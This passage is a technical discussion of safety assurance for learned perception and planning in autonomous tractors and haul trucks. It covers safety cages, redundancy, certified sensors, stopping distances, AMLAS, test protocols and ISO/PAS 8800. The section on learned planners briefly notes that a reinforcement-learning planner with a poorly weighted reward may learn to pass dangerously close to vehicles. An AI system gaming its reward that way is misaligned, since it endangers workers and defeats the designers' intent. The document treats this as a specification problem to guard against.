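Clause 10 of TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces, covers the design of the system around a learned component. ISO and IEC prefer making the system tolerate failures over only improving the AI. They describe supervision, switching and redundancy, which a manufacturer can use alone or together.

In supervision, conventional software limits what the network may command. Engineers sometimes call this a safety cage. If a learned planner commands 45 km/h on a road limited to 30, the supervisor passes 30 to the drive. If the limits are very tight, the machine does little more than follow them, and the network adds nothing.

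In switching, a monitor checks for signs that the network has gone wrong and, if it finds one, activates a simpler backup, such as a conventional controller or a power cut. It must do this early enough for a moving machine to reach a safe state. Recognising the error is hard. A monitor can compare camera images with the training data, but ISO and IEC warn in TR 5469 that simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in that data. The network's confidence is also a poor guide, since classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. A monitor may therefore detect a muddy lens but miss a crouching worker whom the network has confidently labelled as ground.

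Redundancy means using two or more components for the same job. Suppose a machine has two person detectors and stops if either one detects somebody. Each detector misses a person in one of every 100 encounters. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. But if the second detector misses half of the people that the first one misses, the pair fails once in 200 encounters, which is half as often as a single detector.

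Two similar networks are likely to miss the same person. Their developers may have trained them on the same images, in which crouching or half-hidden people are rare, and labelled those images by the same rules. If they also share a camera, both receive the same dim picture in poor light. Writing separate code for each network changes none of this. ISO and IEC suggest using different teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. A different kind of sensor probably helps most, because radar, for example, doesn't depend on daylight or the colour of somebody's clothes. The manufacturer still has to show that the two detectors seldom miss the same person. ISO and IEC mention simulation for this, but it contains only the scenes that somebody thought to include.

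### Limits on position, speed and path

A *geofence* is a boundary in the machine's software. John Deere (2022) says that its tractor continuously checks its position against one, accurate to less than an inch. The software has to start braking far enough from the line to allow for stopping distance, position error and the width of the tool. An assessor should also check what happens if the satellite receiver reports a wrong position, for instance because trees reflect the signal. Even a perfect geofence only protects people outside it. The excavator at Wilpinjong was inside both of the mine's electronic boundaries when the dozer hit it.

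A speed limit is easier to assure, but it depends on measuring speed correctly. Many laser scanners stop the machine when they detect an object inside a *protective field*, which is short at low speed and longer at high speed. In a scanner manual, the German sensor manufacturer SICK tells builders to measure speed with two independently wired sources, such as two wheel encoders. The controls that switch the field also need the same safety level as the stopping function. Otherwise, one faulty encoder could switch a fast-moving machine to the short field. Both encoders can still be wrong at once on a slippery ramp, because locked wheels register zero speed while the truck slides.

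A path checker is conventional software that tests every path the learned planner proposes. It works out the strip of ground that the machine and its tool would cover, and rejects the path if the strip leaves the permitted area or the speed is too high at any point. After a rejection, the machine follows its last approved path or stops.

On a heavy machine, the checker must account for stopping distance as well as check each command separately. A truck travelling at 50 km/h towards the edge of a dump 50 metres away is still inside its boundary, but it may need 78 metres to stop. The checker therefore has to calculate the combinations of position and speed from which the brakes can still stop the truck in time. The planner is unrestricted within those combinations, and the conventional controls take over at their limit. Engineers can prove such limits mathematically with *barrier functions*,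 but the proof depends on the grip they assume. If rain halves the grip, a truck inside the calculated limit may already be unable to stop in time.

A remote stop works without a map or a detector. Caterpillar's *Safely boosting your bottom line* describes the company's version, the A-stop, which everyone who enters the autonomous operating zone carries. But someone has to see the danger and press the button, and at Wilpinjong nobody was watching the dozer that hit the excavator. Even if someone reacts in two seconds, a truck at 50 km/h travels another 28 metres before it begins to respond.

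### Sensors certified to detect people

The protective layer also needs a sensor, because none of these limits protects someone who is already in the machine's path and has no time to press a button. Factories have long used safety laser scanners for this, but manufacturers could once certify them only for indoor use, according to PresseBox's *New test basis for outdoor applications*. The older sensor standard, IEC 61496, covers typical indoor conditions and the detection of adults by shape and reflectivity.

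The IEC published IEC TS 62998-1 in 2019 to cover sensors that protect people where product-specific standards don't cover everything necessary. The manufacturer has to define the objects the sensor must detect and establish how dependably it detects them in rain, fog, dust and other conditions. The specification also covers combining several sensors into one system, and an annex gives the body sizes of children. The specification does not provide for "proven in use" arguments, in which a manufacturer relies on a product's good record in service.

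SICK's range shows what builders can buy. The table combines figures from SICK's *outdoorScan3*, SICK's *safeRS3* and SICK's *multiScan100-S* (2026).

| Sensor | Technology | Longest protective range | Certified level |
|---|---|---|---|
| outdoorScan3 | Laser scanner | 4 m | PL d |
| safeRS3 | Radar | 9 m | PL d |
| multiScan100-S | Laser scanner with 16 layers | 20 m | PL b |

The sensor with the longest range has the lowest performance level (PL). The tractor's stopping function needs PL d, and a haul truck's may need PL e. SICK offers certified application notes for using the multiScan100-S in systems up to PL d, but the builder has to add the other equipment the notes call for. The low level comes from the sensor's single-channel design and limited self-testing, not from fragile hardware. SICK's *MULS1AAS-114322 multiScan165S* (2026), the data sheet for one model in the series, gives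 a mean time to dangerous failure of more than 100 years. It also shows that self-tests detect less than 60% of dangerous faults, and under ISO 13849 a single-channel design of this kind can't exceed PL b.

Buyers can easily pick the wrong range from a data sheet. The outdoorScan3 has a 40-metre warning field but a 4-metre protective field. The multiScan165S can measure bright objects 62 metres away, but its safety range is 20 metres for a target that reflects 10% of the light and 15 metres for one that reflects 5% in strong sun. The safety range for a worker in dark, dusty overalls may well be closer to 15 metres.

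Other suppliers' products don't change this conclusion much. MicroVision advertises the 15-metre safety zone of its *MOVIA™ Safety* as the longest on the market, but the SICK scanner's is longer. Pepperl+Fuchs has an industrial radar that can measure objects up to 25 metres away, but that is not a rated range for detecting a person. Bosch sells radar for off-highway machines as an aid to operators.

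### How far the machine needs to see

A machine's stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay between a person entering the sensor's view and the brakes acting, and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance it travels during the delay and the second is the distance it needs for braking. The values below are illustrative, not measurements of a particular machine.

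| Machine | Speed | Delay | Deceleration | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haul truck, dry road | 50 km/h | 1 s | 1.5 m/s² | about 78 m |
| Haul truck, wet road | 50 km/h | 1 s | 0.8 m/s² | about 134 m |
| Tractor | 10 km/h | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | about 2.7 m |

On a dry road, the longest protective field in SICK's range covers about a quarter of the distance the truck needs. A faster computer would hardly help, because the truck travels only 14 of its 78 metres during the delay. The same formula gives the highest speed at which each machine could stop within a sensor's range:

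| Protective range | Truck, dry | Truck, wet | Tractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 8 km/h | 7 km/h | 13 km/h |
| 9 m | 14 km/h | 11 km/h | 22 km/h |
| 20 m | 23 km/h | 18 km/h | 34 km/h |

*First outdoor safety laser scanner certified to IEC TS 62998* lists mining vehicles among the uses of the outdoorScan3. The scanner's field reaches 4 metres, so it could protect people near a truck manoeuvring very slowly, but not near one travelling on a haul road.

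These speeds assume level ground and a person who stands still. DGUV, the association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second when sizing three-dimensional detection zones. The tractor takes about 1.4 seconds to stop from 10 km/h, and a person walking towards it covers another 2.3 metres in that time. The sensor therefore needs a range of about 5 metres, which is more than the 4-metre scanner provides.

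Slopes matter even more for a truck. On a 10% downgrade, gravity cancels about 1 m/s² of braking, so the truck that brakes at 1.5 m/s² on level ground slows at only about 0.5 m/s². From 40 km/h it would need about 130 metres to stop, even in dry weather. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery — Collision warning and avoidance* (2023), a standard for machines with drivers, gives the same distance in an example with this speed and slope.

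A mine can deal with the shortfall by slowing its trucks wherever people may be, or by relying on access control. A manufacturer can also develop its own long-range detector and assure it under ISO 19014. The 64-laser scanner on Caterpillar's trucks shows that long-range laser sensing is practical, but the manufacturer then has to produce the evidence that would come with a certified sensor. A neural network used as the long-range detector would be at level A1, even if the truck also had a certified scanner for the last 20 metres.

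### Dust, rain and crops

The data sheet for the multiScan165S is unusually specific about weather. It gives a detection probability above 99.9997% at full safety range in fog with 50 metres of visibility, in dust with 100 metres, and in rain of up to 50 millimetres an hour. When fog reduces visibility to 20 metres, the safety range for a target that reflects 5% of the light falls to 9.5 metres. The detection probability applies to defined targets in the stated conditions, so it doesn't cover a person hidden behind a pile of rock or the thicker dust that a haul truck could easily meet when following another on a dry road.

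Older scanners can handle less rain and fog. The outdoorScan3 filters out rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, according to ProcessOnline's *SICK outdoorScan3 safety laser scanner*. It triggers a safe stop when visibility in fog drops below 50 metres, according to Vision Systems Design's *Safety laser scanner from SICK designed for outdoor applications*. Stopping is the right response for safety, but a mine in a foggy valley might lose whole mornings of work. Food & Beverage Industry News describes an add-on from SICK that slows factory vehicles in rain and snow. This would also suit a tractor if its job can take longer.

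Radar works better in dust and darkness, but its field of view can be narrow. The beam of the safety radar in Inxpect's *S203A-WL* is at most 40 degrees wide beyond 5 metres, so at 9 metres it covers a strip about 6.5 metres across. A tractor with a wider tillage tool would need several units. The safeRS3 detects motion, so an assessor should also test it with somebody lying still.

A laser scanner registers a maize plant as an obstacle, just as it does a leg. A protective field that reaches into the crop therefore stops the tractor constantly, while one raised above the crop misses a child or a crouching worker. SICK says that its multiScan100-S can detect the ISO 18497 test obstacle, but that obstacle is a barrel in the open, which is much easier to detect than a person between rows of maize. Tillage on bare ground avoids most of this problem, so a protective layer that is good enough for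 tillage may be useless on the same tractor later in the season.

### False stops and bad stops

If a protective layer stops a machine too often, people may weaken or bypass it. ISO warns in its collision-avoidance standard that false detections can cause alarm fatigue, in which drivers start to ignore warnings, including real ones. The people who run a driverless machine can also grow tired of alarms, and they might shorten the protective field, raise the sensor or restart the machine without looking. Direct evidence of how often this happens on driverless machines is lacking. Deere's customers adapted their machines' settings in a harmless way when they redrew field boundaries because of blowing debris, to keep the machines moving.

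Caterpillar's trained dust filter is another way to reduce false stops, but a protective layer that depends on it is no longer conventional. A safer arrangement has an outer field, where the learned filter can determine whether the truck slows for a distant return, and an inner field, which the filter cannot alter and where any solid return stops the truck. The truck would still sometimes stop for dust, and the inner field would have to cover the full stopping distance at the truck's speed when an object enters that field. The assessor should find out who can change the fields and whether the machine records each change.

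Braking makes some hazards worse, as the slides on slippery ramps showed. The protective layer should therefore slow the truck before the ramp and brake gently when there is enough room. To do this, it needs information about the surface, which a certified scanner doesn't provide. Even with good information, the truck may be unable to stop in time if a person is 30 metres ahead on a slippery slope, however it brakes.

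The layer also has to keep a stopped machine stopped. SICK says the safeRS3 can prevent an unintentional restart while somebody is within its field. In December 2019, trucks drove off as workers boarded them, which a sensor of this kind aimed at the ladder could have prevented.

### What Deere and Caterpillar disclose

Deere's tillage tractor appears to rely on learned perception to stop for people, since the company's 2022 announcement says the neural network determines whether the machine keeps moving or stops. In DTN Progressive Farmer's *Deere Reveals New Autonomous Tech* (2025), a Deere director says the second version's 16 cameras have a longer range, so the machines can drive 40% faster and pull tools twice as wide. If the higher speed depends on the network, the network is at level A1.

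Range alone doesn't explain why these descriptions mention no certified sensor. With the illustrative values above, a tractor working 40% faster, at 14 km/h, needs about 4.5 metres to stop, or a little over 7 metres if somebody is walking towards it. A PL d radar with a 9-metre range could cover that distance directly ahead. The width of the tool, false stops and cost are more likely obstacles, though Deere may also have protective equipment that it doesn't advertise. The radar-based safety sensors on Carbon Robotics' tractor kit suggest the approach is at least feasible on a farm.

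Deere's orchard tractor has one lidar (laser ranging) sensor and three cameras in its front pod, and one lidar and two cameras in each side pod, according to Mobility Engineering's *CES 2025*. It uses the same computers as the tillage version. The lidar could serve as a protective layer if it can stop the tractor without the network, through separately assured controls. If it only supplies more data to the network, the tractor still relies on learned perception. An assessor can check by disconnecting the network's output, putting a test target in front of the tractor and seeing whether it stops.

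Caterpillar discloses more conventional protection for its mining trucks. Caterpillar's *Cat® MineStar™ Command for hauling manages the autonomous ecosystem* (2024) advertises "multiple layers of protection", and the company's product page lists the A-stops, speed limits and fixed priorities at intersections. Caterpillar has not said publicly whether the trucks can stop for a person without relying on the trained dust filter.

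Caterpillar's new construction machines are harder to judge. Construction Equipment Guide reported in 2026 that the company intends them for "complex and chaotic environments", and Equipment World noted that the launch offered limited detail. Their lidar and radar could form a protective layer, but a list of sensors doesn't show which can apply the brakes. For a crowded building site, the assessor needs a diagram of every path from a sensor to the brakes, with each learned component marked. If every path that can stop the machine for a person passes through a learned component, the manufacturer has to specify and test that component as a safety function.

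## Specifying and testing learned perception and planning

A detector or planner at usage level A1 needs its own specification and tests, because no conventional equipment will make up for its mistakes. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for producing both. Hawkins and colleagues developed it at the University of York for machine learning in general, including in cars and cancer screening. AMLAS has six stages: working out what the component must do for safety, writing measurable requirements, preparing data, training the model, verifying it, and installing it in the machine. Each stage ends with a written argument and the evidence for it, and these arguments become the component's part of the safety case.

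AMLAS requires considerable paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a car's pedestrian emergency brake, counts 34 pieces of evidence. AMLAS also assumes that somebody else has already set an acceptable level of risk, so a tractor maker can't use it to decide how many missed people are too many.

### Turning a hazard into a measurable requirement

The maker first states the operating conditions in terms that the machine or its owner can check. For example, "daylight" becomes a minimum light level and "bare ground" becomes a maximum crop height. Hawkins and colleagues require the system to monitor such assumptions in use. In their example, a self-driving car returns control to its driver when it gets too dark. A driverless tractor has to stop instead, while there is still enough light to detect people during the stop. Dirt, raindrops or fog on a tractor's camera can also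 make its images unsafe to use. *ICRA 2025*, from the Munich robotics institute MIRMI, describes work on recognising when this happens.

The hazard "tractor fails to stop for a person" then has to become a requirement about who the network must detect, at what distance and how quickly. Suppose the tractor travels at 10 km/h and takes three photographs a second, like Deere's first version. If a person appears just after one photograph, up to 0.33 seconds pass before the next. Waiting for another photograph to confirm the detection adds 0.33 seconds, and processing adds about 0.1 seconds, so the brakes act roughly 0.8 seconds after the person appears. At the braking rate assumed in the earlier stopping-distance table, the tractor and a person walking towards it would together cover about 6.3 metres before the tractor stopped, so with a small margin the network must detect people at 7 metres.

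"People" also needs a definition. It might cover anyone from a toddler to a tall adult, standing, crouching or lying down, in any clothing, with at least a third of the body visible. The one-third minimum is a choice, and it leaves out anyone who is almost completely hidden. The maker has to protect that person another way, for example by keeping the tractor out of tall crops.

The integrity level determines the permitted number of misses. In the earlier invented example, PL d allowed the tractor's detector to miss one person in 10,000. If the maker reserves half of that allowance for hardware faults, the target becomes one in 20,000.

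Developers still have to translate this into something they can measure on a network's output. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that must identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres away. The network draws a rectangle around each person, so the requirement becomes that no rectangle may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest that would fit. Another of their examples requires the network to identify whether anyone is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93. If this means the network may miss seven people in 100, it allows 700 times as many misses as a limit of one in 10,000. The numbers are only illustrations, but a tractor maker who copied them would have a measurable requirement with no connection to the hazard.

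### Collecting and dividing the data

Clause 9 of TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces, lists the lack of a prior specification as the first obstacle to verification. The training data partly take the place of a specification, but a network may learn them imperfectly and can't learn anything they leave out.

ISO and IEC therefore recommend checking the data against the hazard analysis. For the restart hazard described earlier, the maker would check that the data include people beside a stopped tractor and cover the reasonable variations, such as a farmhand bending over the tool, kneeling behind a wheel or carrying a bale. There must be enough varied examples of each, and changing a detail that a human would consider irrelevant, such as the colour of the farmhand's jacket, should not change the network's output.

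Hawkins and colleagues require data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Photographs from a drone are not very relevant to a camera on a tractor's roof. A collection in which nearly everyone stands upright is badly balanced, even if it contains as many pictures with people as without. Accuracy mostly concerns the labels, which people add by hand. In one medical study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model made 30% fewer errors after its developers replaced labels decided by a majority vote of specialists with labels the same specialists had agreed on through discussion. For a tractor, the labelling rules have to specify whether a boot sticking out of the maize counts as a person.

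Completeness is the hardest of the four. Hawkins and colleagues calculate that 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction make 16,856 combinations. For the tractor, a modest list of five postures, four degrees of obstruction, five light levels, four levels of dust or rain and three ground covers makes 1,200. The maker can't collect equal amounts of data for every combination, but it can identify those with no data and either explain why each gap is acceptable or exclude that combination from the operating conditions.

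Published datasets have large gaps of this kind. *A novel lightweight YOLOv8-PSS model for obstacle detection* uses photographs of people, vehicles and poles along Chinese farm roads, taken between 8:00 and 18:00, and excludes images that bad weather or human error had made unclear. Removing unclear images is normal, but the resulting dataset leaves out much of what a tractor camera records at night or in rain. *Viking Hill Dataset* (2026) combines laser, radar and camera data from a forest and describes plans to include people in later versions. For underground mines, *A Comprehensive Dataset for Underground Miner Detection in Diverse Scenario* (2025) responds to a lack of comprehensive training data by providing thermal images, which don't need light. It is meant to help rescue robots find miners, who may look quite different from miners walking in front of a loader.

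HEP Journals' *New Multimodal 3D Detection Cuts Label Data Demand for Farm Autonomous Machinery* (2026) describes a camera and laser system from China Agricultural University that is meant to detect obstacles with few or no labelled samples. This could make training cheaper, but testing would still need labels, because counting the people a network missed requires knowing where they were.

The maker divides the data into three sets. Developers train on the *development data* and compare candidate models on the *internal test data*. A separate team holds the *verification data* and uses them only on the model that the developers propose to release. Hawkins and colleagues insist on hiding this last set, because developers who have seen a failure can train the network to pass that one example without correcting the general weakness. (Machine-learning engineers call part of the development data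 "validation data", which has nothing to do with validating the tractor.)

Developers should split training and verification data by farm and day, not by individual image. If consecutive photographs of the same person end up in both sets, the network will be verified on pictures nearly identical to ones it was trained on, and its score will be too high.

### Training, freezing and testing the network alone

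Developers train several candidate networks, choose one and set its *threshold*, the score above which the software treats something as a person. A lower threshold misses fewer people but causes more needless stops. Hawkins and colleagues require a log of these decisions, which lets an assessor check whether someone raised the threshold late in the project to reduce customer complaints about needless stops.

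The maker then freezes everything that affects the output: the parameters, the threshold, the image processing and the version of the network converted for the tractor's computer. Even a small later change can invalidate earlier test results. Engineers try to keep safety measures in conventional software separate and test each one, but ISO and IEC warn that training examples added to reduce one risk can affect how a network handles others. If the maker adds 10,000 pictures of crouching workers, it has to test the network again on pictures of standing workers.

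Verification data should concentrate on difficult scenes that are still within the operating conditions, such as a half-hidden worker at dusk in light rain. Such scenes are rare in ordinary recordings, so the miss rate measured on this data will probably be higher than the rate in the field. The maker can't use it to estimate field performance without knowing how common each kind of scene is in the field.

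Test results also need to be broken down by type of miss. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) sorts missed pedestrians by whether surrounding objects, other pedestrians, or both hid them, and puts pedestrians in plain view into separate categories. A tractor that misses a person behind a hedge needs a different remedy from one that misses a person in the open. More training may not help with the hedge, but a miss in the open at 5 metres should worry the assessor a good deal.

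Some tools measure how many of a network's artificial neurons respond during testing, modelled on coverage measures for conventional code. Hawkins and colleagues consider them useful for finding unusual inputs but not strictly equivalent to code coverage. *Formal verification* uses mathematics to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated range. For example, an engineer can prove that a network's answer for one photograph stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 0.06. Hawkins and colleagues point out that this does little to show how the network will perform in rain, which changes a photograph in ways that such a small limit doesn't describe.

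### What detector experiments have found

Public results for construction sites fall far short of one miss in 10,000, though they count people in images rather than encounters. *Integration of Object Detection and Small VLMs for Construction Safety Hazard Identification* (2026) tested a small network that detects objects in camera images. It found 98.1% of the labelled graders but only 87.5% of the labelled workers, missing one in eight. Of the objects it labelled as workers, 14.4% were something else. The network was meant to supply a hazard-identification program, and these figures would be unacceptable for braking an excavator.

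False alarms can come from associations a model learns in training. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) tests models that judge from a picture whether an excavator could hit a worker. Researchers took construction photographs from a collection of 10,013, removed all the workers, and made two versions of each scene, with the same worker pasted near the excavator in one and far from it in the other. A sound model should raise the alarm only when the worker is near. The paper's title attributes the false alarms to a learned association between workers and excavators, which outweighs the visible distance between them. The experiment measures distance within the picture relative to the excavator's size, so it does not show how well the models judge distance in metres on the ground.

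*Unsupervised Memory-Enhanced Video Transformers* (2026) describes a camera network for a farm rover that does not need a definition of a person. The network is trained on 5,400 images of rapeseed fields without obstacles, so that it treats anything unfamiliar as an obstacle. It was tested on 3,000 images from rapeseed and 7,800 from maize, a crop absent from the training data, at speeds up to 1.2 metres a second. Using a new crop is a good way to test how the network handles an unfamiliar site, but the test images came from only 18 sequences, all recorded near one French village. The obstacles were mostly things like hoses, posts and tarpaulins, with people appearing occasionally. The tests must therefore include few separate encounters with people, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that the network detects them reliably.

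*Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes work in New Zealand's kiwifruit industry in which a network mistook a tree trunk and a rubbish bin for people. It also compares a network that receives only distances with one that also receives the strength of the returned signal. In some scenes, one network detects a person the other misses, so combining them might help.

Low light remains a common problem. According to EurekAlert!, a science news service, an improved farmland detector found everyone in low-light scenes where the original might miss people. Its *mean average precision*, a score that combines missed objects and false alarms across many thresholds, rose by 7.6%. An assessor can't convert that score into a miss rate at the threshold the tractor will use. Common detection methods are also known to be weak at detecting people lying in high grass.

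These studies were mostly meant to compare algorithms, and manufacturers may have much better detectors that they don't describe publicly. But an assessor can only count the evidence that a tractor's maker provides.

### Why frame accuracy misleads

Suppose a detector misses 10% of people in single frames, and the tractor takes ten frames of each person it approaches. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the same person in all ten frames is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. A mediocre detector would then seem to exceed any target in the safety standards.

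Now suppose that the network never detects one person in 1,000, perhaps because they are lying under a grey blanket. It misses the other 999 in about 9.9% of frames, independently as before. The overall frame miss rate is still 10%, so the test report looks the same. But the tractor now misses at least one person in 1,000 for the whole approach, about ten million times as often as the first calculation suggested. Reducing the miss rate for the other 999 from 9.9% to 1% would greatly reduce the overall frame miss rate, but the number of people missed for the whole approach would stay almost the same.

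Combining frames has similar limits. In an example by Hawkins and colleagues, a car's detector is accurate in only 80% of frames, so the system follows the majority of recent frames. With nine independent frames, this reduces the miss rate from 20% to about 2%. But if the network misses a crouching worker in 70% of frames, the same vote raises the miss rate to about 90%. Voting also takes time. At three frames a second, a tractor travelling at 10 km/h covers 7.4 metres between the first frame and the ninth, and needs another 2.7 metres to stop, so a 10-metre detection zone is slightly too short.

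In another of their examples, which is safer, the system ignores brief gaps in detection once it has identified a pedestrian, because people don't vanish. This helps when somebody walks behind a post, but not when the network never detected the person.

A useful test report lists the encounters in which the machine failed to detect a person, grouped by kind of person and condition. It should also record the distance to the person at the first detection that led to a stop, because a tractor that detects somebody only in the last two frames of an encounter may still hit them, even though the person counts as detected.

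### Simulation, track and site

Simulation lets the maker test scenes that would be too dangerous to stage, such as a child running out from behind a trailer. It also gives the exact position of everyone in the scene. TR 5469 recommends checking that the simulator suits the purpose, can reveal the faults in question, has sound code and agrees with real measurements. For people detection in forests, *Cybersecurity Pathways Towards CE-Certified Autonomous Forestry Machines* (2024) lists what would need validating: the virtual sensor, the light and rain, and the way simulated people move. Hawkins and colleagues note that simulators often handle laser reflections poorly. Simulated dust may be unreliable too, so the maker of a mining truck should compare simulated and real dust recordings before using any simulated result as evidence.

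The next step is testing on a track, and several protocols now exist for farm robots. The Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network (ARRNet) in Britain uses two live tests in sequence. In ARRNet's *HRI* (2025), the robot can stand still while adults in light, dark or high-visibility clothing move in front of it, sometimes partly hidden. An observer counts the detections, but there is no pass mark. In ARRNet's *Safety* (2025), the robot then drives towards dummies, trolleys and boxes. *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture* (Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2025) describes protocols from NARO, Japan's national agricultural research organisation, and from ARPA, a French-led project.

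| Protocol | What stands in for a person | Conditions | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARRNet stopping test | Dummy 1.6 to 1.8 m tall, standing or moving on a trolley | 0.5 to 1 m/s, firm dry ground, 100 to 1,000 lux | Detection in 95% of trials, 300 mm clearance, no collisions |
| NARO tractor test | ISO 18497 test obstacle | Obstacles ahead of and behind the tractor | Warning, then a stop without contact |
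| ARPA 1 | ISO 18497 test obstacle | Calm surroundings | Alarm, then a stop without contact |
| ARPA 2 | ISO 18497 test obstacle | Artificial fog and rain, robot standing still | Detection at the edges of the warning and hazard zones |
| ARPA 4 | Heated child dummy, standing or lying in two directions | Field or orchard rows | Stop without contact |

ARPA 4 is the test most relevant to people whom a detector is likely to miss. agrifoodTEF, a European network of test sites, says on its *ARPA 4* page that a test takes about five days and uses artificial crop rows and a laser system that tracks the robot. The manufacturer owns the report, so a buyer has to ask for it.

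ARRNet's stopping test is for robots with a footprint under 2 square metres and would be a poor basis for approving a large tractor. It requires at least five repeats of each trial. A 95% detection rate allows one person in 20 to go undetected, 500 times the one in 10,000 in the earlier example, although the ban on collisions is stricter. The light range excludes night and bright sunshine, which can exceed 10,000 lux. The half-second reaction limit starts at detection, so a slow detector could pass. Like the principles in ISO 18497, which contain no compulsory pass mark, the test shows that a robot has basic ability but not that it reaches PL d.

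A few days of testing on a track can't cover much weather. In *REDA*, Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues (2022) describe an outdoor test stand in Germany that ran day and night, moving a child-sized dummy around 15 detection systems, including lasers, radars and cameras. It made more than 6,000 measurements of each system over 250 days. Every six milliseconds, the stand recorded where the dummy was and whether the sensor reported something in its detection area. These records give separate scores for misses inside the area and false detections outside it.

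The published example tests a conventional laser scanner. When fog reduced visibility to less than 200 metres, the scanner reported objects well outside its set area. In another comparison, its detections matched the set area better with a reaction time of 80 milliseconds than with 320. At its top speed of 2.3 metres a second, the test dummy can move 0.7 metres before the sensor responds at the slower setting. A learned detector could go through the same test, but thousands of measurements with one dummy cover weather far better than the variety of people.

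RWTH Aachen's *EgaRoh.CASmin* is building a similar long-term test bench for lasers, radars and cameras in a working mine, and plans to check simulations against its results. Such a test bench can show how dust and vibration affect a sensor over months. A quarry owner would still need to test the finished machine on the quarry's own benches and ramps, with the clothing and vehicles its workers use.

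On site, the maker can first run the network without letting it control anything and compare its output with an independent record. *Mobile Ground-Truth 3D Detection Environment for Agricultural Robot Field Testing* describes how three sensor stations around a harvested maize field tracked a robot moving at up to 20 km/h. If such stations also tracked people, the maker could use them to find people the robot passed without detecting, which it can't do from the robot's own logs. Krause, Röttgermann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Field Trials and Evaluation Methods for Sensors used in Perception Systems* that site tests have to follow the farming year. A team that misses the weeks when the maize is tall may have to wait until the following summer.

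The results also become outdated because of *drift*, the last of the obstacles in clause 9 of TR 5469, in which real conditions come to differ from the training data. For example, if a mine issues new dark-blue overalls, the miss rate of an unchanged network could rise, and the maker would have to decide whether to retrain it and seek approval again.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It doesn't apply to tractors or haul trucks, but their makers can borrow from it. It works alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standards for functional safety and for the safety of the intended functionality. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), the first step is to decide which parts of the system ISO 26262 still covers. On a tractor, the trained network would then fall under the AI methods, and the brake controller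 would stay under ISO 25119.

The most useful addition is a requirement to feed weaknesses found in operation back into the specification. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) includes such weaknesses among the sources from which developers should derive AI safety requirements. If a tractor fails to recognise someone in a rain poncho, the maker would add ponchos to the requirements and the test data as well as the training images. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) likewise describes the safety argument in ISO/PAS 8800 as an activity that spans the system's whole life.

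AMLAS covers operation in less detail. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises it for concentrating on development and relying largely on manual work. This is a little harsh, since Hawkins and colleagues do require monitoring after installation, but they refer readers elsewhere for the full argument about operation.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already divided the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for each component. AMLAS has the same gap. The tractor's target of one in 20,000 was based on an invented rate of encounters and an arbitrary share for hardware, and neither AMLAS nor ISO/PAS 8800 supplies real figures for these.

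### Learned planners

A tester can usually tell whether a person was in front of the tractor, but judging whether a planner chose correctly is much harder, because many paths across a field are acceptable and staying parked may be the safest choice. ISO/IEC TR 5469 calls a reliable source of right answers a *test oracle* and warns that one is difficult to build for systems that learn by trial and error. It suggests comparing the planner with a well-tested alternative, or changing the design so that the planner moves to usage level C.

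The maker can specify what every acceptable path must satisfy instead of defining the best path. The truck must be able to stop within ground that its sensors have confirmed is clear. It must stay a set distance from edges and people, and take bends slowly enough for the actual grip. It should not stop where others will have to squeeze past, as happened on the ramp in October 2018. These rules can conflict, for example when a person walks onto a slippery ramp, so the specification has to state which takes priority.

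Testers can draw scenarios from the incident records. For the wet ramp, the maker might vary the truck's speed, load, slope and grip, and the moment when another vehicle appears. Testing every combination of ten values for each of these five factors takes 100,000 runs, which is feasible only in simulation. TR 5469 allows testers to choose runs at random, according to how often conditions occur, or with extra weight on dangerous ones.

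AMLAS needs adapting for planners because it concentrates on learning from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The reward becomes part of the specification. If a planner earns points for tonnes moved and loses too few for near misses, it may learn to pass close to light vehicles even when the training works as designed.

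Some driving systems combine perception and planning in one network that turns images into movements. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) proposes reusable safety arguments for vision-language-action (VLA) systems, a family of these designs that also processes language. If a dozer used this design, its maker could measure whether it stopped for people. But if it failed to stop, an assessor couldn't tell whether the network had missed the worker or had detected the worker and planned the wrong movement, unless the network also reported what it detected.

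Formal verification is more useful for a planner than for a camera network, because a planner may take only a few numbers as input. Hawkins and colleagues cite a neural network that gives steering advice to unmanned aircraft to prevent collisions. Engineers proved that it doesn't give inconsistent alerts within certain regions of its inputs. For a haul truck, a comparable proof might show that the planner never commands more than 20 km/h when the reported grip is below a set value. As with barrier functions, the proof would depend on the grip value being right. It also wouldn't prevent the planner from driving towards a worker the detector had missed.

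Field experiments on planning have mostly used objects that can't move unexpectedly. *Research on autonomous obstacle avoidance of mountainous tractors* tested a tractor among real slopes and gullies with simulated stones, stakes and trees. This tests terrain better than a flat track would, but it doesn't test what happens when a worker steps aside in the same direction as the tractor.

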